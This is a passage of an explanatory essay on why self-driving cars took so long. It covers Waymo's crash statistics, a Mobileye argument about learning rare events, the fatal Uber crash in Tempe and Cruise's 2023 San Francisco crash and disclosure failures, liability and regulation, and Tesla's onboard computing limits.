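Less severe crashes are much more common, so the evidence about them is much better. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of fault. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where human drivers would have been in about 58. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where it had 15 and human drivers would have had 404.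 The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, where it had 88 and human drivers would have had 169.

Those are Waymo's own numbers, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

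Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four of the 78, including one in Santa Monica where a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit a child near a school.

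When the Waymos themselves made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In October 2025 a routing error sent one onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, although it was not qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it, but an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. In another case, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

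Critics make several fair points about the data:

- Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, because the company has driven few miles on them.
- None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.
- The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says there is no good count of the miles that sober people drive.
- Blocked ambulances and similar problems rarely show up in crash statistics, as safety advocates complained in Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*.
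- Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and other companies don't, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them.
- Waymo pools every version of its software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

Waymo's cars also drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, the journalist David Zipper (2026) answers "We don't know".

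That is right about deaths and about driverless cars in general, but too sceptical about Waymo and injuries. An independent study and the company's own data both show a large reduction, and the omissions are too small to explain a gap between 3 serious crashes and 58. Within its service areas, Waymo has very probably passed the average human driver. The project, which Google began in 2009, took about 17 years to do this, and nobody has shown that a car can do the same on every road.

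### The long tail

Driving involves an enormous number of very rare situations that have little in common, such as a ramp closure, a foot under a wheel or a freeway entered by mistake. Together they are common enough to matter, and engineers call them the long tail.

If there were a million kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a car would meet one of them every 100 miles. If it killed someone in one of every 10,000 such encounters, it would cause a death every million miles, about a hundred times the human rate. Recording more driving would help only slowly, because a fleet that had driven 271 million miles would have met each kind fewer than three times on average, and about one kind in fifteen not at all.

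### Why rare events are so hard to learn

In May 2026 two leaders of Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argued that the problem is worse than this because common situations interfere with learning rare ones. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analysed a network that learns to drive by imitating recordings of people. They argued that the interference arises because a common situation often has several right answers and the recording shows only one. For example, a driver on an empty road might reasonably take either lane.

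The model is a very simple network with one hidden layer, and its input is a list of *d* numbers. Nine times in ten, the training program shows it a common example with two equally good answers, and a coin flip decides which one the recording contains. Otherwise it shows one of many rare examples, each with a single right answer. The program corrects the network after every example.

Take one rare example that appears with probability *p*.

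1. To get it right, the network's numbers have to move in one particular direction. Each time the example appears, the correction moves them a step that way. After *T* training examples it has appeared about *pT* times, so the useful movement, or signal, is about *pT*.
2. The common examples move the numbers too. The network may already know that both answers are equally good, but the program still corrects it towards whichever one the recording shows. These corrections point in random directions, so they average zero, but they don't cancel exactly. *T* random steps typically end up about √*T* from where they started.
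3. The random steps are spread over *d* dimensions, so only about 1/√*d* of each lies along the direction that matters for the rare example. The noise in that direction is therefore about √*T* × 1/√*d* = √(*T*/*d*).
4. The ratio of signal to noise is *pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*).
5. The network learns the rare example reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, which means that *T* has to be at least about 1/(*dp*²).

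Because *p* is squared, a situation that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many examples to learn. With *d* = 1,000, an event that occurs in one example in a million takes about a billion examples, and one that occurs in one in ten million takes about 100 billion. The network sees the event about 1,000 times before learning it in the first case and about 10,000 times in the second. The squared scaling applies only to events rarer than 1/*d*, because for more common events the formula gives fewer than 1/*p* examples, the number it takes on average to see the event once.

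Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then extended this from one event to the whole tail. They assumed that the situations follow a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common has a probability proportional to 1/*i*^β for some β above 1. Once the network has learned everything more common than the *i*-th situation, its remaining error ε is the total probability of the rest, which shrinks in proportion to *i*^(1−β). Solving for *i* gives *p*ᵢ in proportion to ε^(β/(β−1)), and putting that into the formula gives

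T ≳ 1 / (d × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

With β = 2, the exponent on ε is 4, so each extra nine multiplies the number of examples needed by 10,000. With β = 1.25, a heavier tail, the exponent is 10 and each nine multiplies it by 10 billion. Karpathy's march of nines is less demanding, with each nine taking the same amount of work. Both could be right only if the supply of useful data grew by the same large factor in every period of work.

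### Does the result apply to real cars?

The algebra works for the simple network, but there are good reasons to doubt that it describes a real one. The most important is that the right answers to the rare examples can be random and unrelated, so learning one doesn't help the network with the next. A real network that has learned to steer around a fallen ladder has probably learned something about fallen mattresses. Marcus thought deep learning lacked this ability to generalize, and the model excludes it by assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse than theirs.

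Engineers can also change *p*. If they show the network its rare recordings ten times as often, the formula requires a hundredth as many examples. They can also simulate variations on a recorded event. Neither method helps much with a situation nobody has recorded or thought of, but because engineers can change *p*, the formula is a warning about careless data collection rather than a limit on learning. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept much of this. They say their analysis doesn't rule out end-to-end learning, and call for "smarter approaches to data".

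Their argument from language models is weaker. They cite the Chinchilla law, from a 2022 DeepMind study of how language models improve with more text, and say that error falls as *T*^(−α), where *T* is the amount of training data and α is below 0.1. At α = 0.1, cutting the error from one in 100 to one in 10,000 would take 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as much data. They present this as a warning for driving, where the error rate must be far lower still.

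But the Chinchilla law is about a language model's loss, which measures how little probability the model gave, on average, to the word that came next. That is different from how often it does something wrong. Nobody can know which word will follow "my favourite colour is", so even a perfect model has some loss there. Similarly, a driving model that gives each lane of an empty road a 50% chance has some loss on every example, even though it never makes a mistake. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's own common example works this way. Cutting crashes a hundredfold therefore need not require cutting loss a hundredfold, which in many cases would be impossible.

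The size of the exponent is also doubtful. The Chinchilla study split the loss into a floor that more data cannot remove and a part that shrinks as the data grows, with an exponent of about 0.28. With that exponent, a hundredfold cut would take about 14 million times as much data, far less than 10²⁰ times. The derivation produces an exponent of 0.1 when β is 1.25, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give no measurement of β for situations on the road, and the estimate depends almost entirely on it.

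Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Some of its rivals rely on end-to-end learning, and the post ends by directing readers to Mobileye's Meteor agent as a way around the problem. This is a reason to want outside evidence that the result carries over to real driving, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

### Text has a long tail too

Language also has a long tail. A few words make up most of any page, while most words in a dictionary hardly ever appear, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use natural language as their example of a tail with β = 2. So the long tail alone can't explain why language models improved much faster than self-driving cars.

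Vance's explanation is that people judge the two by different standards. They score most machine-learning models on the average case, where a rare failure barely changes the total, but self-driving cars have to match human performance in the worst case. A chatbot that gives a useless answer to one question in 1,000 scores 99.9%, and the person who got the bad answer can ask again. If a car mishandles one situation every 1,000 miles, and only one in 1,000 of those failures kills somebody, the car is still about a hundred times as deadly as a human driver.

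Tests built for the average case can't detect the difference. By the same 3/*F* rule that gives Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, a model with a perfect score on MNIST's 10,000 test images could still have an error rate of three in 10,000. Several of the images are also so ambiguous that a perfect score would mean little. Researchers had little reason to build bigger tests, because 99.9% accuracy is close enough to perfect for sorting letters or suggesting search results.

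Training has the same bias. Training a language model reduces its average prediction error over all the text, so a phrase that appears once in a hundred million words has almost no effect. That is about the right priority for a chatbot, because one odd phrase does its reader little harm. But training a car to imitate the average moment of driving would give almost no weight to the second before a collision, when its behaviour matters most.

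This advantage comes from how people use text, and it can disappear. Vance worked on AI for the McDonald's drive-through, where the worst case was a machine insulting a customer. Human staff do this so rarely that she estimated a language model would need to be 99.99999996% reliable to match them. Her team instead barred the model from generating text and limited it to lines that people had approved in advance. An AI agent that carries out thousands of unchecked steps also loses this advantage, because one bad step can spoil everything after it.

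## Two crashes and how much harm people accept from machines

Crash rates don't measure how people react to a single bad crash. Uber and Cruise each had a crash that did lasting damage to its self-driving project. Investigators documented both in enough detail to show what the software got wrong and who bore the consequences.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software.

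The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which relies on the car's own records.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
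|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

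The sensors detected her in time for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away and needed roughly 140 feet to stop, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. But the software failed to predict her movement. It predicted an object's path from its label and recent track, and it discarded the track whenever the label changed. It assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the report that Fortune (2019) quoted, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

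Herzberg's crossing was a fairly ordinary event, not one from the long tail of rare situations. When the city later counted pedestrians along that stretch of road, it found 66 in one day, although a nearby concert had probably raised the number. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, so the fault was fairly easy to fix once somebody had noticed it.

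When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human time to take over, but the car didn't alert the human when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, without trying to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

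This design relied on an attentive human. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the video of its operators. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

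Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk, a county attorney who took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, wrote to that office that she had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Another Fortune (2019) article reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Uber sold its self-driving division to Urmson's company, Aurora, at the end of 2020.

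### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside it to take over. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over because, according to Cruise, its software had classified the collision as a side impact. It had not detected that she was underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023).

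Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible, but it was dangerous here because the car's software had misidentified what the car hit. A human driver who had just run over a pedestrian would very probably have known.

Cruise made matters much worse over the following days. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the state. By the firm's account, more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, whose driver the police later found "most at fault". Cruise's staff decided to play a video of the crash for the regulators and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly,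 and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

The regulators' accounts are less favorable to Cruise. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full footage only on 13 October. Cruise employees claimed that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, had declined an offer to see the video. According to the CPUC, one of its officials declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had never offered it, and that the footage arrived on 19 October in reply to a data request. Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA, the federal regulator, the day after the crash. But according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, two written reports that Cruise filed with the agency omitted the dragging, and Cruise corrected them only on 3 November.

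On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, citing both safety and misrepresentation (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Newsday reported that Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

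Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and GM, concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise's staff had meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that the company agreed to pay $500,000 and that prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the agreement within three years. Cruise's admission makes the law firm's conclusion harder to accept.

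Cruise's fines were small. California's utilities commission fined it the maximum of $112,500, according to Claims Journal (2024), and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. With the criminal fine, the total was about $2.1 million. The injured woman's settlement was larger, between $8 million and $12 million, according to Fortune (2024). GM had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, as IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* reported, and it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, so the three fines came to less than one day's savings. General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. It does not mention the crash, though Cruise had lost a year to it while Waymo kept growing.

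### Why one crash stops a fleet

In 2018, the year of Herzberg's death, 36,560 people died in crashes on US roads, the NTSB told the Senate. The NTSB had earlier counted nearly 6,000 pedestrian deaths in 2016, about 16 a day. A driver who causes one of these deaths may lose their licence, be sued or go to prison, but other human drivers can keep driving.

There is a good reason for most of this difference, though some of it may be prejudice against machines. Suspending a careless driver's licence takes that driver off the road, but Cruise's 950 cars in effect shared one driver, and any of them might have done the same thing in the same position. The DMV reasoned this way when it stopped Cruise's driverless test cars too, although the car in the crash had been running under a different permit. Sharing a driver also helps the company after a crash, because one software update can correct the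 whole fleet, while a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving.

A driverless car company can lose its whole business over a single failure, even if its average record is good. Cruise said the crash caused its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The risk of such a loss gave Cruise a strong reason to keep safety drivers longer and expand slowly, and would have done so even under quite lenient laws.

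### How much safer than people?

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, from December 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier set out two opposing arguments about the harm driverless cars do. A neurosurgeon had called the cars a "public health breakthrough" and compared holding them back to withholding a treatment that clearly works. The other argument came from a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence*. One of its writers objected that a drug trial with so many deaths would have stopped at once, and that a drug company can't excuse those deaths by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway.

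The drug comparison favours the neurosurgeon. As a commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out, trials don't stop because a patient dies. They stop, roughly, when more people die with the treatment than without it. By that standard, a driverless car only has to be slightly safer than human drivers.

Most people want self-driving vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from self-driving vehicles and others the risk from human drivers. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risk levels that equal shares of each group would accept. They found that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk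 about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Americans' attitudes, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) trace the demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers partly to overconfidence. Most drivers think they are better than average, so a car that only matches the average driver seems to them like a step down. People also tend to lose trust in an algorithm after a mistake they would forgive in a person. If the overconfidence explanation is right, part of the demand rests on an error, because most drivers can't be better than the typical driver.

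These margins are hard to reach and take even longer to prove. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers has gained about 0.7 of a nine over them, and one a hundred times as safe has gained two nines. By the 3/*F* rule, showing a death rate one-fifth of the human rate takes nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death, and showing one-hundredth takes 27.5 billion. At 4 million miles a week, that is about six and a half years for the first and about 130 years for the second. On injury crashes, Waymo's own figures already put it slightly past Liu's margin of four to five times.

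But surveys record what people say about a risk, and many of those people have never had the chance to take it. AAA, the American motoring association, found in early 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. A small minority of people can fill every existing robotaxi, so widespread distrust does little to slow a service's early growth. Distrust matters much more to regulators, because they also answer to people who, like Herzberg, never chose to take part in the test.

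### Who answers for the mistake

When a car has no driver, there is usually no human to blame, so claims go to the company that built or ran it. Cruise paid millions to a woman its car hit after another driver had already hit her. The company is also liable for every mistake it fails to foresee, since the passenger hasn't agreed to check the car's driving.

With driver assistance, the human at the wheel is responsible, and manufacturers make this explicit by warning them to keep watching the road. The Tempe crash shows the weakness of this arrangement, even though Uber's car was a prototype and its operator a paid employee. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. The NTSB found that an attentive person could probably have responded in time, because Herzberg was visible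 well before the alert. But as the software improves, the human has less to do and finds it harder to keep paying attention. A warning doesn't make that any easier, though it does give the human the legal duty to watch the road.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami reached a verdict on a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides, a young woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for his dropped phone. The jury held him mostly responsible, but it put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

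Chatbot companies also rely on warnings, which have usually worked better for them because a reader has time to check an answer. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed the claim in May 2025, giving weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and to the journalist's disbelief. The journalist had checked the accusation and never published it. Nobody could have checked the Cruise car's decision in that way between its stop and its attempt to pull over.

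*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tests the limits of that defence. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations with one of its chatbots. The app reminded users that everything its characters said was made up. But Garcia's complaint was about the app's design and its effect on a child, which such a reminder does little to address. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app, rather than the ideas in its conversations, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible.

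This is a limited change. A court let a family treat a chatbot as a possibly defective product, much as people treat cars, but the ruling was preliminary and concerned a child and a companion app. It doesn't make OpenAI liable for each wrong answer to an adult. For most uses, the person who reads the answer still bears most of the consequences of trusting it, which let companies release chatbots that still made frequent mistakes. Companies have less of this protection when users stop checking the answers, so liability is a harder question for agents that act unattended.

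### Did the law hold driverless cars back?

Some people in the debate over Bouchard's essay claimed that regulation was the main obstacle. If so, driverless cars should have spread early wherever the rules were loose. Arizona's governor invited companies to test there in 2015. When Herzberg died, the state had no process for reviewing the safety of a test before it began, and it still had none by late 2019, as the NTSB complained. After the crash, the governor barred Uber from testing but not Waymo.

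Waymo started a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs in 2018 and opened rides without a safety driver to the public in October 2020. For years afterwards it ran only a few hundred cars there because of its caution, its costs and the limits of its software, though the law would have let it run thousands.

California was much stricter. It required separate permits for testing and for carrying paying passengers, and its utilities commission didn't allow Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides at all hours in San Francisco until 10 August 2023 (CPUC, 2023). Yet by June 2026 Waymo had driven nearly as many driverless miles in the Bay Area as in Phoenix, where it had started years earlier. Strict rules delayed the start in San Francisco, but rapid growth came at about the same time in both places, after the technology had improved. These dates can't fully separate the causes, because a company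 developing one product for several states may hold back everywhere if one large state is slow to approve it. Still, given what happened in Arizona, permits probably don't explain most of the wait.

Cruise's history supports the same conclusion. Shortly after the August approval, one of its cars collided with a fire engine and a passenger went to hospital. Cruise agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco's streets*). It lost its driverless permits 75 days after the approval, while Waymo, which operated in the same city under the same rules, kept its permits.

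In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The car had slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and the injuries were minor. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day, and published a claim that, by its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. This is the company's estimate about its own crash, and it takes the car's initial speed as given. NHTSA opened an investigation into the better question of whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school with children around. The NTSB also opened an investigation.

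Waymo kept its cars on the road while regulators investigated. Its case differed from Cruise's in how severe the injury was, how the car behaved after the impact and how quickly the company told regulators what had happened, so we can't tell from the two cases which difference mattered most. Waymo's case does show that regulators did not automatically stop a fleet when one of its cars hurt a pedestrian, even a child outside a school.

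## Tesla's onboard computer and the limits on a model that rides in a car

Driverless cars were slow to arrive in Arizona despite its loose rules, so much of the delay must come from the engineering. The car's computer may be one cause. A chatbot runs on racks of chips in a data centre, but a car has to carry the chips that drive it. This limits how much the chips can cost, how much power they can draw and how long they can take, and so how large a model they can run.

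### Why the car can't ask a data centre

A car moving at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds. If its computer took 5 seconds to respond, as chatbots often do, the car would travel 150 metres before it began to brake.

Unreliable connections are a bigger problem than average delay for a car that relies on a remote server. A good mobile connection can carry a short message to a server and back in under 100 milliseconds, but connections drop in tunnels and on country roads, and they slow down when many phones share a mast. Even if only one answer in 10,000 came late, a car making ten decisions a second would have to drive without an up-to-date answer about every 17 minutes.

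The car also collects too much data to send to a remote computer. EE World estimates that one radar with four receiving channels produces 24 megabytes a second, and that a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, produces about 1.5 million points a second.

Driverless cars send requests for help over the network, as Waymo's did when San Francisco's traffic lights failed, but only about questions that can wait while the car is stopped.

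### A driving computer in 2018

In *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018), Lin, Zhang and colleagues gave a car's computer 100 milliseconds to get from camera image to decision, because the fastest human reactions take 100 to 150 milliseconds. Ordinary drivers take about 850 milliseconds to respond to something unexpected and 2.2 seconds to reach full braking.

The researchers, at the University of Michigan, then built a driving system from the best published software of the time, with separate programs to detect objects, track them and locate the car. They judged it by the slowest response in 10,000. On a server with 16 ordinary processor cores, that response took 9.1 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels about 270 metres. With accelerators, chips suited to the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks, it took 16.1 milliseconds, in which the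 car travels about half a metre. Averages would have hidden some dangerous delays, since the program that located the car took 41 milliseconds on average on the ordinary processors but 294 in the worst cases.

Accelerators solved the timing problem, but their power use reduced the car's range. The chips had to sit in the passenger cabin because other parts of a car can get too hot for them, and every 100 watts of computing then needed another 77 watts of air conditioning. One ordinary processor and three graphics processors at full load would cut the range of an electric Chevrolet Bolt by 6%. Including cooling and map storage would raise the loss to 11.5%. Custom chips could reduce the loss to about 2%.

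Doubling the image resolution raised one detection network's accuracy from 80.3% to 87.4%, but none of the designs could process Quad HD images within the 100-millisecond limit. Lin and colleagues concluded that computing power was still holding back accuracy. Their measurements are more than eight years old, and both chips and networks have changed a great deal since.

### What the battery and the buyer can bear

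Tesla designed its own chip for Hardware 3, the onboard computer it introduced in 2019. The computer has two of these chips, so that one can take over if the other fails. Each performs about 72 trillion operations a second and draws about 36 watts.

One chip draws 36 watts, which is very little power for a car. A 55 kilowatt-hour battery lasts about ten hours at 30 miles per hour, and in that time the chip uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.65% of the battery. Ten times as much of the same hardware would use 6.5%, and a hundred times as much would use 65%.

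This rough calculation understates the computer's energy use, because the car carries two chips. The pair uses 1.3% of the battery, so ten pairs would use 13%. If cooling adds 77% to that, as Lin and colleagues assumed, they would use nearly a quarter. But a car on a motorway empties its battery in fewer hours, so the computer's share is smaller, and newer chips do more work per watt. A carmaker could probably fit ten times the computing power, but not a thousand times.

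Price is a tighter limit for private cars. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles per hour uses the car for 400 hours, so its computer sits idle more than 95% of the time. A chip in a data centre can serve different users all day. A robotaxi also works most of the day, so its owner can justify a much more expensive computer than a private buyer can.

### Tesla's promise about Hardware 3

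Starting in 2019, Tesla told buyers that every car had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving" and charged up to $15,000 for the software, according to Electrek (2026). In April 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability" to drive unsupervised. Quartz (2026) reported that about 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras to do so.

Musk blamed memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read a network's adjustable numbers out of memory. It matters most for transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer that writes its output piece by piece has to go through all its numbers again for each piece. Suppose a driving decision takes ten pieces and must be ready in 100 milliseconds, and each number takes up one byte. The bandwidth then sets a ceiling on the size of the model:

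| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Data it can read in 100 ms | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3, as Tesla announced it | 68 GB/s | 6.8 GB | 680 million numbers |
| Hardware 3, by Musk's latest account | about 28 GB/s | 2.8 GB | 280 million |
| AI4, its successor | 224 GB/s | 22.4 GB | 2.2 billion |

The middle row comes from Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), reports that Musk put Hardware 3's effective bandwidth at about an eighth of AI4's, when by design it should have been a third. He blamed a component that Tesla had licensed from another company and said the problem looked like a hardware bug. He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the problem. Until then, Tesla had said that driving needed more computing than the company had expected.

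If Musk is right, some of the shortfall was bad luck with one chip and isn't evidence of how hard driving is. But the chip doesn't fully explain why the 2019 promise failed, because AI4 has more than three times the bandwidth that Tesla announced for Hardware 3, and owners of AI4 cars still have to watch the road.

Tesla says AI4 is good enough for unsupervised driving. It has already shipped a revision, AI4.5, which appears to have three chips instead of two, and has announced an AI4 Plus for 2027. Electrek suspects that AI4, like Hardware 3, will turn out to be inadequate. Companies often improve chips that already work well, so the revisions are little evidence of that by themselves. But Tesla was wrong about Hardware 3 for years, so its assurance about AI4 is weak evidence too. On its October earnings call, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027 and skipped a popular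 shareholder question about Hardware 3 upgrades, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

A data centre's owner can install new chips without users noticing, but for those upgrades Tesla would have to replace the computer, cameras and wiring in each car. In April, Axios reported in *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) that 3.5 million cars were affected, 40% of all Teslas on the road, and that Tesla had given no price or date for the upgrades. In the meantime, Tesla planned a "Lite" version of its software for those cars.

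IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla reduced the memory planned for its upcoming AI5 and AI6 chips so that it could make more of them for its humanoid robots. Musk expects the cut to have a negligible effect on performance.

### Why not fill the boot with processors?

If the onboard computer were the main obstacle, a company with enough money could fill the boot with processors and have a driverless car years before anyone else. Losing 12% of its range to the extra hardware would be inconvenient but tolerable for a robotaxi, which can recharge between rides.

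Companies had more or less tried putting more powerful computers in their cars by 2018. Tesla promised a computer ten times as powerful as the Nvidia system in its cars. Piekniewski replied that two ordinary gaming graphics cards would provide the same improvement, and that many companies' test cars already had that much computing power, along with expensive lidars. Those cars still could not drive themselves reliably.

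Waymo's cars had lidar, radar, cameras and graphics processors by then, but the company still took years to open driverless rides to the public, even in the Phoenix suburbs. Limited onboard computing therefore can't be the whole cause of the delay.

Tesla's limited onboard computer could still be part of the reason it trails Waymo. Waymo, whose cars carry more computing power, reached driverless operation first, while Tesla, which relies on cameras and a cheap computer, has yet to let private owners look away from the road. But Waymo also had better sensors, detailed maps and the freedom to choose its streets, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from the processors. Extra processors also help only if there is a better model to run on them.

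### What a larger driving model buys

In 2025, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested whether larger models drive better. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, they trained 84 transformers, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model received 5 seconds of traffic data and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, much as a language model predicts the next words.

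The prediction error fell smoothly as the training computation grew, roughly along a power law, as it does for language models. Under a power law, cutting the error by the same proportion always takes the same multiple of computation. The engineers found that the best use of ten times the computation was to make the model about four times larger and train it on nearly three times as many examples.

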